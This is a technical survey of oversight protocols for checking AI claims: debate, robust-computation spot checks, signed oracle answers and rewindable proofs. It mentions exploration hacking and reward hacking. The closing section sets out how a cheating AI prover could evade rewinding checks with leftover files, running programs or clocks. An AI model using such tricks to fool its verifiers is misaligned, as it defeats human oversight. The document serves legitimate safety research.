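The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but the procedure that constructs it needs the true answers. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK AI Security Institute, asks when a faster procedure might be possible. It also notes that most real arguments have at least one unstable point. For example, if the debaters misinterpret the question, everything that follows may be useless.

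Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether stability is necessary and which kinds of problems have stable arguments. They suggest that debaters could prove the mathematical parts of an argument in Lean and use estimates for the parts that rest on uncertain evidence. Their protocol does not include counterarguments, and its guarantee covers average results, not every debate.

### One side argues for the truth

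If Alice makes a false claim and Bob does not challenge it, the verifier accepts it. Chen and colleagues therefore object that one model has to be truthful. Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they accept that only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting.

Defenders of debate reply that neither model has to be honest from the start. In the formal protocols an honest strategy wins, so training the models to win should make them honest. This reply assumes that the models try to win during training. In exploration hacking, which UK AISI lists as an unsolved problem, a model withholds its best answers so that training does not reinforce them.

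*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters can follow the rules and tell the truth but still disclose information they should not through the transcript.

### The debaters have similar abilities

A stronger dishonest model might produce arguments that a weaker honest one cannot answer. In doubly-efficient debate, extra computing power does not help the dishonest model, as long as the honest one can carry out the computation and predict human answers. Prover-estimator debate needs an estimator with more computing power than the prover, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times during training for each update of the prover.

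Two copies of one model have equal abilities, but they also share gaps in their knowledge. If Alice makes a mistake out of ignorance, Bob will probably miss it too.

Debate's success also depends on how much more capable the debaters are than the judge. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability in a 2025 comparison of four oversight games, but success rates fell in all four as the supervised model grew stronger.

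### Training finds the winning strategy

Training may never find a winning strategy, even if one exists. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who receive a series of questions and are told only the judge's verdict after each debate. They know a set of rules the judge might be using, but not which one. For some of these sets, competing debaters never learn to answer correctly, while cooperating debaters do so after a fixed number of mistakes. These cases were specially constructed, so they do not show how often competition fails in practice.

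Prover-estimator debate offers a partial defence. In its equilibrium theorem, Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then responds nearly as well as possible. If Alice's strategy is also nearly optimal against such responses, and the stability and knowledge requirements hold, Alice answers almost all questions correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that developers can tell from Alice's average payoff whether training has succeeded. This test is reliable only if Bob has learned to respond well, since a weak Bob would let a dishonest Alice score highly.

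Some encouraging evidence comes from training experiments. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies models trained on another AI model's ratings. Reward hacking means getting high ratings without doing the task well. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with the standard method. It also cites experiments in which training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

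Developers may not be using these oversight protocols yet. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

### The judge decides correctly

Even a few wrong verdicts during training can cause debaters to make many more mistakes. Lechner and colleagues constructed problems that debaters can learn with d mistakes if the judge is always right, but on which k wrong verdicts lead to on the order of dk mistakes. If d = 10 and the judge is wrong 1% of the time, the debaters could be wrong about 10% of the time, ignoring constant factors. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees labels that are wrong 1% of the time, the learner's error rate can approach 1%.

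Carro and colleagues tested human judges on little-known scientific and technological topics. About half the judges started with a false general belief about the topic. Debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single model arguing for one answer brought no improvement. The judges chose between two answers, so 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Weighted voting among several judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

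Debate did not reliably help AI judges. Without instructions about prior beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance. When similar judges discussed their answers in groups, judges in a correct minority gave up the correct answer more often than judges in a wrong minority adopted it.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) also looked at how human judges reach their verdicts. Those who relied on physical evidence tended to be more accurate, but the samples were small.

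Defenders can reply that these experiments require much more of the judge than the formal protocols do. Carro and colleagues' judges had to weigh a whole exchange of free-form arguments, whereas the verifier in doubly-efficient debate checks one disputed step. A narrow question leaves less room for persuasion, but people can still share a misconception about it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 theorems allow the oracle's answers to vary at random, but do not address what happens when the oracle is simply wrong on some questions.

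## One prover when the computation is robust or the oracle has structure

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen et al., ICML 2026) gives protocols that use a single prover, without a second, truthful model. They work for computations whose result does not depend on a few oracle answers, and for oracles that are low-degree polynomials. Neither case covers the exclusive-or of random oracle answers, for which no efficient single-prover protocol exists.

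### Results that survive some wrong answers

Suppose a company has received 10,000 complaints, and a model outputs the claim that most of them are about billing. The oracle is a person who reads one complaint and says whether it is about billing. If the person would say yes to only 4,000 of them, the claim is false. A dishonest prover needs at least 5,001 yes answers to make the claim look true, so at least 1,001 of the answers it relies on must be wrong.

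A computation with ℓ oracle queries is ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most εℓ of the answers change. On these complaints, the majority vote is 0.1-robust because 1,000 changes cannot produce a majority. The exclusive-or of 10,000 answers flips whenever one answer changes, so it is ε-robust only for ε below 1/10,000, which allows no changes.

The robustness of a vote depends on the input. If 5,001 of the 10,000 answers are yes, one change reverses the result. Chen and colleagues required the same ε to hold for every input, but Guan and colleagues later required ε to hold only for the input the parties are checking.

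When later questions depend on earlier answers, changing one answer can also change the questions that follow. The definition counts only answers that differ from the oracle's answers to the new questions. A search that uses 20 yes/no questions, each chosen based on the previous answer, is therefore usually not robust, because one wrong answer can change the rest of the search even if every later answer is correct.

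### A proof about a list that nobody has written down

Let Q be the list of all the computation's oracle queries, each with the oracle's answer. If the claim is false, every list that would lead to acceptance differs from Q in more than εℓ places. This suggests using a proof of proximity, whose verifier reads only about 1/ε entries and rejects inputs that are far from valid.

But a proof of proximity requires the verifier to read those entries reliably, and no reliable copy of Q exists, because writing one would take ℓ oracle queries. The verifier therefore has to ask the prover for the entries, and the prover can lie in two ways. It can give a false answer, which the verifier detects by asking the oracle the same question. It can also give a true answer to the wrong question, for example by sending complaint 12 again in place of complaint 17. The verifier can easily look up complaint 17,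 but in other computations the question itself may be the result of a long calculation.

If no question depends on the answer to another, the questions follow from the input by an ordinary computation without an oracle, and the GKR protocol can check them. The whole protocol then has three steps:

1. The parties run the proof of proximity for the claim that Q leads to acceptance. The verifier can wait until the end to read entries, so it finishes with a set of about 1/ε positions and a condition that the entries there must satisfy.
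2. The prover sends the questions and answers at these positions. The verifier checks the condition and puts each question to the oracle.
3. The parties run the GKR protocol to show that the computation really asks these questions at these positions.

If the last two steps succeed, the prover has almost certainly sent the true entries of Q, so the check works as if the verifier had read Q directly. Since Q is far from every acceptable list, the condition very probably fails.

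A verifier could also check a simple majority without a prover by polling a random sample of complaints. To detect a margin of ε, the poll needs on the order of 1/ε² answers, compared with 1/ε when a prover helps. For computations that combine the answers in more complicated ways, the verifier may learn nothing about the output from a random sample.

### Questions that depend on earlier answers

Suppose people first sort the complaints by topic, then answer further questions that depend on how they sorted them. Let Q₁ and Q₂ be the lists of questions for the two rounds. The prover can no longer use the GKR protocol to show that the questions in Q₂ are the right ones, because they depend on the oracle's answers to Q₁.

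A second proof of proximity, for the claim that Q₁ leads to the questions the prover sent from Q₂, would show only that some list close to Q₁ leads to them. Many lists are close to Q₁, and even a small change to Q₁ can alter a question in the second round. The prover could wait to see which entries of Q₂ the verifier requests, then choose whichever nearby list suits it.

Chen and colleagues prevent this with checksums, as in the batch proofs for long computations. The prover first sends a checksum of each list. At most one list within the permitted distance of the true list matches its checksum, so the prover can no longer switch between versions. Each proof of proximity must also show that the lists match their checksums. The parties work backwards from the output to Q₂, then to Q₁, and finally use the GKR protocol to check the questions in Q₁ against the input.

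The soundness argument runs in the opposite direction. The GKR protocol and the verifier's own queries ensure that the entries from Q₁ are genuine. The proof about Q₁ therefore ties the prover to a single list close to Q₁, which determines the questions of the second round. The verifier can check the answers to those questions with the oracle, so the proof about the second round also concerns a fixed list. If the verifier accepted a false claim, these fixed lists would contain at most εℓ wrong answers and still lead to the false output, which robustness rules out.

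With d rounds of questions, the proof covering the first i rounds tolerates a fraction iε/d of wrong answers, so the total number of queries is proportional to (d/ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/d). For ε = 0.1, this expression is 55 with three rounds, compared with 10 for a single round.

### When the verifier saves time

The table gives the four results of Chen and colleagues, omitting constants, logarithmic factors, the length of the questions and the dependence on the security level. D is the depth of the circuit and n is the length of the input.

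| Setting | Sound against | Verifier's time | Verifier's queries | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, independent questions | every prover | εℓD + 1/ε + n | 1/ε | D |
| Robust, d rounds of questions | every prover | d(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | d/ε | dD |
| Robust, any questions | bounded provers | 1/ε + n | 1/ε | constant |
| Low-degree oracle | bounded provers | n | 1 | log n |

The term εℓD, which comes from the messages in the proofs of proximity, can be large. For a million questions, a depth of 100 and ε = 0.1, it is 10 million, or ten times the number of questions.

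When D is greater than 1/ε, a simpler method takes the verifier less time. The prover sends its claimed answers to all ℓ questions, one bit each, so a million answers take up 125 kilobytes. The prover then uses the GKR protocol to show that these answers lead to the claimed output, and the verifier checks a random sample of them with the oracle. Because the prover has fixed every answer in advance, the method works without checksums even when questions depend on one another.

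The verifier can also reduce εℓD by using a smaller ε, since a computation that tolerates 10% wrong answers also tolerates 0.01%. In the example, ε = 0.0001 lowers εℓD from 10 million to 10,000 but raises the number of queries from about 10 to about 10,000. This could be worthwhile if the oracle is a database and ℓ is enormous, but not if people have to answer the queries, because their time costs far more than the verifier's computing time.

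### Twenty spot checks

The third protocol in the table avoids the term εℓD by assuming that the prover cannot find hash collisions. The prover writes the full list of questions and answers and sends only the root of the list's hash tree. It then uses Kilian's protocol to show that it knows a list with this root and that the computation, when given the answers in the list, produces exactly the listed questions and accepts. The verifier picks 2/ε random positions, the prover reveals the entries there, and the verifier compares each answer with the oracle's.

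For ε = 0.1, the verifier makes 20 spot checks. A list that supports a false claim has wrong answers in more than 10% of its entries, so each check has a less than 90% chance of missing them. The chance that all 20 checks miss them is at most 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. With 132 checks, it falls below one in a million. These figures are the same whether there are 10,000 complaints or 10 billion.

The published protocol allows no mismatches, but an honest prover that mispredicts 1% of people's answers fails at least one of 20 spot checks about 18% of the time. A verifier could instead make 200 checks and allow up to eight mismatches. An honest prover would then average about two mismatches, while a list with 10% wrong answers would average about 20.

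Guan and colleagues later constructed a faster protocol for robust computations. They note that none of these protocols has been implemented and that the verifier must do much more work than in debate.

### Are real tasks robust?

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption when people answer the queries. People make mistakes, so a result that a few mistakes could reverse would not mean much. This argument is convincing for claims about averages and majorities, such as the share of a model's replies that people find helpful.

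The robustness assumption is less convincing when a single flaw matters. If a contract has 1,000 clauses and one is bad, twenty spot checks would miss it 98% of the time. The same problem arises in searching for one security hole in a large program or one dangerous instruction in a long plan. Much of what people would want to check about a powerful AI system is of this kind.

Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps if all the questions concern the same thing, such as whether a summary is fair, but it does little for the contract. If 21 people judge each of the 1,000 clauses, there are 21,000 answers, and changing 11 of them can reverse the verdict on one clause and therefore on the whole contract. The review can therefore withstand at most ten wrong answers, so the verifier needs 4,200 spot checks. That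 is fewer than 21,000, but more than four times the work of asking one person about each clause.

For the contract review to be robust, each clause would have to affect a large share of the answers. One could ask people whether a random half of the contract contains an unacceptable clause, and repeat this with many different halves. A single bad clause would then change about half of the answers. But each question would require someone to read 500 clauses, so two questions would take as much reading as the whole contract. Chen and colleagues leave open how to turn the idea of redundancy into a general theory, and which realistic oversight tasks are robust.

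### Who certifies the margin?

None of the robust protocols tests whether the computation is robust. The verifier has to know a value of ε in advance, and if the true value is smaller, a false claim may pass. For a vote, finding the exact margin means collecting all the answers, which is the work the verifier wanted to avoid.

Guan and colleagues could calculate the margin exactly in their experiment because their oracle was a small neural network whose answers they had computed beforehand. Their circuits took a majority vote among the network's guesses about a handwritten digit, each based on six visible pixels. They used only images for which the circuit was at least 1/8-robust, and the median robustness among these was about 0.3. The experiment therefore does not show how often unselected tasks are robust.

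For a simple vote, a verifier can avoid the robustness assumption by requiring a margin in the prover's list. Suppose it accepts only lists with more than 6,000 yes answers out of 10,000. If the spot checks show that at most 1,000 answers are wrong, more than 5,000 people really would say yes. This is sound even when the true vote is close, but the prover can no longer prove a narrow majority. More complicated computations may have no simple margin to require, and finding the smallest set of changes that reverses the output can mean searching an enormous number of sets.

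People's mistakes use up part of the margin. Suppose the questions are independent, the review tolerates 10% wrong answers, and people misjudge 3% of the questions. Only 7% remains for the prover's false answers, so the verifier needs 29 spot checks instead of 20. The 3% error rate must also hold for texts the prover supplies, not just ordinary ones.

The protocols also require a description of the computation, including which queries it makes and how it combines the answers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement excludes tasks that people do not know how to carry out, even in principle.

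### One query to a low-degree oracle

The fourth protocol makes no assumption about the computation, so it works even for the exclusive-or. It does assume that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial over a large finite field and answers queries at every point of the field.

Suppose the oracle squares numbers modulo 101, and the computation queries it on 3 and 5. The prover encodes the queries in the polynomial G(z) = 2z + 1, so that G(1) = 3 and G(2) = 5. It encodes the answers in F(z) = G(z)² = 4z² + 4z + 1, so that F(1) = 9 and F(2) = 25. It sends polynomial commitments to both and uses Kilian's protocol to show that the computation makes the queries in G and accepts given the answers in F. The verifier then draws a random point u, the prover reveals G(u) and F(u), and the verifier checks with a single query that the oracle's answer to G(u) is F(u).

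If a dishonest prover wants the second answer to be 26, it can commit to 4z² + 5z, which is 9 at z = 1 and 26 at z = 2. If the verifier draws u = 7, the prover must reveal 15 and 29. The oracle returns 15² = 225, which is 23 modulo 101 rather than 29, so the verifier rejects. In general, the number of points at which a false polynomial escapes detection is at most the circuit's size times the oracle's degree, which is tiny compared with a field of, say, 2^128 elements.

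In the example, the verifier queries 15, although the computation queried only 3 and 5. A person could not answer such a query, for the same reason that a lawyer cannot judge clause (2, 3) of a contract.

Databases are more suitable, because every table has a low-degree extension. But someone the verifier trusts has to evaluate that extension, which takes about a million multiplications per query for a table with a million entries. The database's operator also has to keep the table fixed. A company could do this for its own records, but nobody holds a fixed and complete copy of the web. Chen and colleagues see the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn. They don't yet have a protocol for such oracles, which might include some kinds of human judgement.

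### Signed answers

An operator that verifiers trust this much could sign its ordinary answers instead. In a digital signature scheme, the signer signs messages with a secret key, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key. Chiesa and colleagues have the oracle return each answer with a signature on both the question and the answer. Alessandro Chiesa and Eran Tromer had used a signed random oracle in 2010.

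The prover runs the computation and keeps a record of every question, answer and signature. Checking this record is an ordinary computation that needs only the public key. The prover can therefore use Kilian's protocol to show that it has a record in which all the signatures are valid and the computation accepts. To prove a false claim, the prover would have to find a hash collision or forge a signature on a wrong answer.

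Having the oracle sign its answers works for every oracle-aided computation. It works even for the exclusive-or of random answers because a prover that flips one answer has no signature for the changed answer. The verifier contacts the oracle only to get the public key.

However, signatures do not reduce the number of questions that people have to answer. A predicted answer has no signature, so the prover needs a real answer to every question. A review of 1,000 clauses takes 1,000 signed judgements, the same number of judgements as a direct review. Signatures are useful when the answers exist anyway, as with database entries or laboratory results, or when many people want to check the same claim.

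Chiesa and colleagues suggest that trusted hardware could evaluate a database or a model and sign the results, a physician could sign medical judgements, and a laboratory could sign its measurements. Verifiers have to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and to protect the key. For a computation like the exclusive-or, one false answer that has been signed is enough to reverse the result.

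The signer must also always give the same answer to the same question. A physician who judged a case afresh each time might give different answers, and the prover could keep asking until it got a favorable one.

### Keeping the data secret

Chiesa and colleagues developed the signed protocol for claims about confidential data. For example, an employer may need to know that an employee is fit to work at heights without seeing the employee's medical records. A drug company may want to convince a partner that a molecule has passed certain tests without revealing its structure.

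The spot checks for robust computations can reveal secret data, because the verifier sees the questions it checks. For example, a question about whether a molecule binds to a target contains the molecule's structure, so a single check reveals that structure to the verifier.

Chiesa and colleagues prove that without signatures, no protocol can avoid this in general, even if the verifier can run for longer than the computation takes. Their proof uses a table with one row for each of 2^m possible molecules and one column for each of m tests. Every entry is a random bit available only from the oracle, and 0 means the molecule passed the test. The prover claims that some molecule passed every test, and the secret is which molecule that is.

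With probability about 37%, no molecule passed every test and the claim is false. A dishonest prover can then pick a molecule at random, pretend that its row contains only zeros, and otherwise run the honest prover's program. The verifier sees exactly what it would see if the molecule had passed, unless it queries the oracle about that molecule. A verifier that reliably rejects false claims must therefore usually query the oracle about that molecule.

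But the verifier cannot tell the two situations apart before it queries the oracle, so it also queries the secret molecule when the claim is true and the prover is honest. To do so, it has to identify the molecule, which it could not have done alone because, with m = 100, a million queries cover at most a million of the 2^100 rows.

Debate does not solve this problem. If both debaters know the secret, a dishonest one can tell the verifier. If only one knows it, the other debater and the verifier can together do what the single verifier in the proof does, and learn the secret the same way.

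With signed answers, the verifier does not need to query the oracle about the secret. The prover uses a zero-knowledge version of Kilian's protocol to show that a valid signed record exists without revealing anything else about it. The signer still sees the data, since the physician has to read the records and the laboratory has to test the molecule. The public claim must identify whose records it concerns. Otherwise, an employee could obtain signed answers about a healthier colleague.

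## Rewinding the model to question it again

Spot checks work only if the prover has fixed all its answers before it learns which ones the verifier will check. Kilian's protocol ensures this with a hash tree, so it is sound only against provers that cannot find hash collisions. If the prover is an AI model on a computer that the verifier controls, the verifier does not need the hash tree. The verifier can save the model's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask another question. This rewinding leaves the model with no memory of the first question, so it cannot adapt its second answer to it. Cross-examination in debate relies on the same ability to question fresh copies of a debater. Guan and colleagues used rewinding in a single-prover protocol that checks robust computations, those whose output is still correct when a small share of the oracle's answers are wrong.

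### A prover that forgets the question

Suppose three points are all connected to one another, and the prover claims that one can colour them red and blue so that connected points always differ. This is impossible, because two of the three points must share a colour. A written proof would be a list of three colours. The verifier reads two of them at random and accepts if they differ, so it catches the lie with probability at least 1/3.

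A prover that answers one question at a time can always pass by saying "red" to the first question and "blue" to the second, whichever points they concern. But if the verifier restores the prover's original state before asking the second question, each answer can depend only on the point asked about. The prover's answers for the three points are then fixed, even if nobody writes them down, so the verifier again catches the lie at least a third of the time.

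In a rewindable interactive proof, the prover is a function that assigns a reply to every sequence of verifier messages. The verifier may ask for the reply to any sequence, whereas in an ordinary interactive proof it follows a single sequence that grows with each message. Soundness must hold for every such function, however hard it is to compute. If the prover makes random choices, the saved state must include its random numbers.

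### From long messages to short answers

Most practical proof systems start from an interactive oracle proof, in which the prover sends a long message (the "oracle") in each round and the verifier reads only a few positions of it. Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and Spooner introduced the notion in *Interactive Oracle Proofs*, and Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum introduced it independently. A probabilistically checkable proof is the special case with a single message.

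More rounds can make the proof much shorter. A single written proof often needs a separate sub-proof for every part the verifier might examine. With several rounds, the prover first fixes the main part, the verifier picks a few places in it, and the prover writes sub-proofs only for those. For example, *Short Interactive Oracle Proofs with Constant Query Complexity, via Composition and Sumcheck* (Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and colleagues, 2016) gives a three-round proof that some input satisfies a given circuit. The proof's length is proportional to the circuit's size, and the verifier reads a constant number of positions.

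Sending such long messages would take the verifier too much time, so the rewindable version replaces them with questions:

1. When it is the prover's turn, it computes its long message, keeps it, and replies with an empty message. The verifier saves the prover's state.
2. To read a position of that message, the verifier restores this state and asks for the position.
3. Before it asks for another position or continues with the next round, the verifier restores the state again, so the prover never knows which positions the verifier has read.

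This conversion does not increase the soundness error. Take any cheating prover P in the rewindable proof, and let ρ₁, …, ρⱼ₋₁ be the verifier's messages before the j-th long message. For every position q, define

sⱼ(q) = P(ρ₁, …, ρⱼ₋₁, q),

which is the prover's reply if the verifier asks for position q at that point. Together these replies form a complete long message sⱼ. It depends only on what the verifier has already sent, so a cheating prover in the original interactive oracle proof could send sⱼ as its j-th message. The verifier would read exactly the same symbols and accept with the same probability. The original proof limits this probability for every prover, so the limit also holds for P. The argument uses no cryptography.

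Two provers that cannot communicate could replace the restored copies, but this would take more computation. The verifier would put all its questions to one prover, ask the other one of those questions at random, and compare the two answers. With 100 questions, this raises a soundness error of 1/3 to 0.993, and the verifier needs about 165 repetitions to bring it back to 1/3.

### Checking a robust computation

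The honest prover runs the computation and records every oracle answer and gate value. It then encodes this record with an error-correcting code, so the encodings of any two different records differ in a large share of positions. Without the code, a dishonest prover could record every oracle answer truthfully and falsify only the last gate, and a verifier that read a few positions would probably miss the false value.

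The parties use an interactive oracle proof to show that the encoding is close to the encoding of a valid record. In a valid record, every ordinary gate has the right value for its inputs, and the output is the claimed one. The verifier then picks about 1.8/ε oracle gates at random, recovers each gate's question and answer from the encoding with the prover's help, and asks the oracle the same questions.

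The verifier can accept a false claim in three ways. First, it may accept an encoding that is not close to any valid record, with probability at most 1/12. Second, it may recover wrong values from a good encoding, also with probability at most 1/12. Third, the record may be valid but lead to a false output. By robustness, more than a fraction ε of its oracle answers are then wrong, and the random checks miss all of them with probability at most 1/6. The total error is at most 1/3, and running the proof 26 times, each time from the prover's initial state, reduces it below 2⁻⁴⁰.

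For a circuit with S gates, n input bits and m output bits, the costs of one run are as follows, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors:

| | Cost |
|---|---|
| **Preprocessing by the verifier, once per circuit** | n + m + S |
| **Verifier's time for each claim** | n + m + 1/ε |
| **Verifier's oracle queries** | 1/ε |
| **Prover's time** | n + m + S + 1/ε |
| **Rounds** | log(n + m + S) |

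The theorem requires each question to the oracle to have length at most a fixed power of log(n + m + S). Among Chen and colleagues' protocols for robust computations, only the one with a hash tree has a verifier this fast, and that protocol guarantees only that the prover runs in polynomial time.

During preprocessing, the verifier reads the whole circuit, which takes at least about as long as evaluating it without the oracle calls. General circuits require a step like this because changing a single gate can change the output. Unlike the GKR verifier's preprocessing of an irregular circuit, this preprocessing contains no challenges, so the verifier can reuse it for any number of inputs.

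### Voting on handwritten digits

The oracle in Guan and colleagues' test with handwritten digits was a copy of the neural network that judged the 2018 debate experiment. It guesses the digit correctly from 59.4% of random sets of six pixels, called views. Each circuit tests whether most guesses from many views of one image match a given digit. Guan and colleagues used 50 images, selected for robustness, and ran the protocol once for each image and circuit size with a soundness error of 2⁻⁴⁰. The two largest sizes used only 49 and 47 images because the remaining images did not have enough different views. The table gives medians, and its times are multiples of the time it takes to evaluate the circuit directly.

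| Oracle calls in the circuit | Verifier's queries | Direct evaluation | Verifier's time | Prover's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁸ | 76 | 0.064 µs | 6,976× | 4,809× |
| 2¹⁴ | 75 | 3.73 µs | 172× | 237× |
| 2²⁰ | 76 | 238 µs | 3.97× | 64.8× |
| 2²² | 76 | 953 µs | 1.17× | 60.9× |
| 2²⁴ | 78 | 3.83 ms | 0.39× | 59.2× |
| 2²⁶ | 80 | 15.5 ms | 0.12× | 58.8× |

The verifier is faster than direct evaluation only above about seven million oracle calls. This comparison favors direct evaluation, because the network's answers were already in a table and each lookup took less than a nanosecond. If a person needed a minute to answer each question, 2²⁶ questions would take 128 years without a break, while 80 would take an hour and 20 minutes.

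### Sampling without a prover

The verifier could also settle these votes by polling a random sample of views, without a prover, as Guan and colleagues acknowledge. At the median robustness of about 0.3, the true share of yes answers is at most 20% or at least 80%, so the sample gives the wrong majority only if its share is off by at least 0.3. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling errors, the probability of this for k random views is at most

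e^(−2k · 0.3²).

This falls to 2⁻⁴⁰ at k ≈ 154, or at about 125 with a sharper bound. The protocol's verifier made 74 to 80 queries, so the prover only cut the number of queries by about half. The experiment therefore measures the protocol's overhead on a task that does not need the protocol.

The prover helps more when the vote is closer. For ε = 0.01 and the same error, the verifier needs about 2,800 queries with a prover and 139,000 without one.

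A random sample can also fail when the margin is large, if the result depends on how particular answers relate to one another. Suppose 10,000 complaints form 5,000 matching pairs, and the claim is that people would give the same answer to both complaints in most pairs. If 90% of the pairs agree, 2,000 answers would have to change to remove the majority, so the result is almost 0.2-robust. With a prover, the verifier needs about 130 queries. A random sample of 130 complaints contains less than one complete pair on average, so it gives almost no information about agreement.

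*A Characterization of Constant-Sample Testable Properties* (2016) makes this limit precise. It proves that a fixed number of random answers is enough to test a property of a list of any length essentially only if the property depends on the share of yes answers in each of a fixed number of groups. *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2025) extends the result to testers with limited computing power and to sample sizes that grow very slowly with the length of the list.

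A verifier that already knows the pairs can sample whole pairs instead of single complaints. The prover becomes useful when finding which answers belong together takes a long calculation, or when later questions depend on earlier answers. Guan and colleagues' circuits involve neither, so their experiment does not test the most relevant cases.

### The speed of a prover without hashing

In a second experiment, Guan and colleagues compared rewinding with Flock (Bünz, Rothblum and Wang, 2026), a SNARG that proves many evaluations of the hash function BLAKE3 at once. Computing BLAKE3 involves no oracle. Flock uses hash trees to turn an interactive oracle proof into a single message, whereas Guan and colleagues made the same proof rewindable. Their prover was 1.8 to 2.1 times faster. For about a million steps of BLAKE3, it took 10.6 seconds on one processor core, while Flock's took 19.8.

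Part of the gain comes from leaving out the hash trees. The prover doesn't have to finish encoding its long messages, because it can compute the rest of a row when the verifier asks for it. The rewindable proof can also use a smaller field and a lower security level, because a cheating prover cannot retry in private as it can with a SNARG. Ben-Sasson and colleagues call such retries a state restoration attack, since the prover in effect rewinds the verifier.

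An interactive version of Flock with hash trees would also give the prover only one attempt, so it could use the lower security level without rewinding. Guan and colleagues did not measure how much each change contributed.

### Memory that survives a restore

Rewinding replaces an assumption about the prover's computing time with one about its memory. Ben-Sasson and colleagues warn that assumptions of this type can be hard to enforce, such as the assumption that several provers cannot communicate. Guan and colleagues emphasise that soundness fails if a cheating prover has storage outside the saved state.

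In the example with three points, the prover needs only a single bit that survives the restore to pass every time. It answers "red" and sets the bit, then answers "blue" if it finds the bit set after the restore. A clock also works if the prover can tell from the time that it is answering the second question.

A language model without tools has little opportunity to do this. Its state consists of its weights, the text so far and the random seed, and whoever runs it can restore all of these. An agent, which is a model that also uses files, programs and online services, leaves traces in many more places. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined 12 systems that save and restore agents, and grouped them by what they restore:

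| Restored | Examples | What can keep later information |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and task progress | LangGraph, CrewAI | Files, running programs, online services |
| Project files | Hermes, Cline | Running programs, other files, online services |
| A whole virtual machine | E2B | Online services, anything stored outside the machine |

Wu and colleagues call it "newer-state carryover" when part of an agent keeps information from after the save. They study the danger that an agent resumes work after a failure with, say, a test result for a different version of a file. But the same leftover information would let a dishonest prover detect that the verifier had already questioned it. If the verifier restores only the conversation, the prover can leave itself a note in a file. If the verifier restores only the files, a program that is still running can hold in memory what they contained before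 the restore, as *DeltaBox* (2026) points out.

Even restoring a snapshot of the whole machine does not undo a sent email or a change to a website. The verifier can avoid this problem by disconnecting the prover from the outside world before taking the first snapshot. An honest prover needs the oracle only while it runs the computation, and can answer everything afterwards from its record. The theorem allows the prover to query the oracle throughout, but it defines an oracle as a fixed function whose answers never depend on earlier questions. A website that the agent can edit does not meet this definition, and neither does a person who remembers the agent's earlier questions.

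Restoring can also make an honest model fail the check. *ACRFence* (2026) reports that language-model agents make different tool calls after a restore, so a model that generated each reply afresh could contradict itself. In Guan and colleagues' implementation, an ordinary program stores the long messages and looks up the positions, so the same query always gets the same reply.

Their efficiency figures assume that saving and restoring the prover takes no time. The verifier reads 64 columns of the encoded record and restores the prover before each query. *DeltaBox* reports that restoring an agent's files with Git, a tool for tracking versions of files, takes 0.1 to 1 second. At one second each, 64 restores would add about a minute to a check that takes the verifier two milliseconds to compute. Restoring a virtual machine or a large model also requires copying its memory.

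The verifier also has to control the computer that runs the prover, or trust hardware that enforces the restores. A developer can do this with its own models during training, but a customer who uses a closed model over the internet cannot, because the provider could claim to restore the model while sending every question to a copy that keeps the earlier ones in memory.
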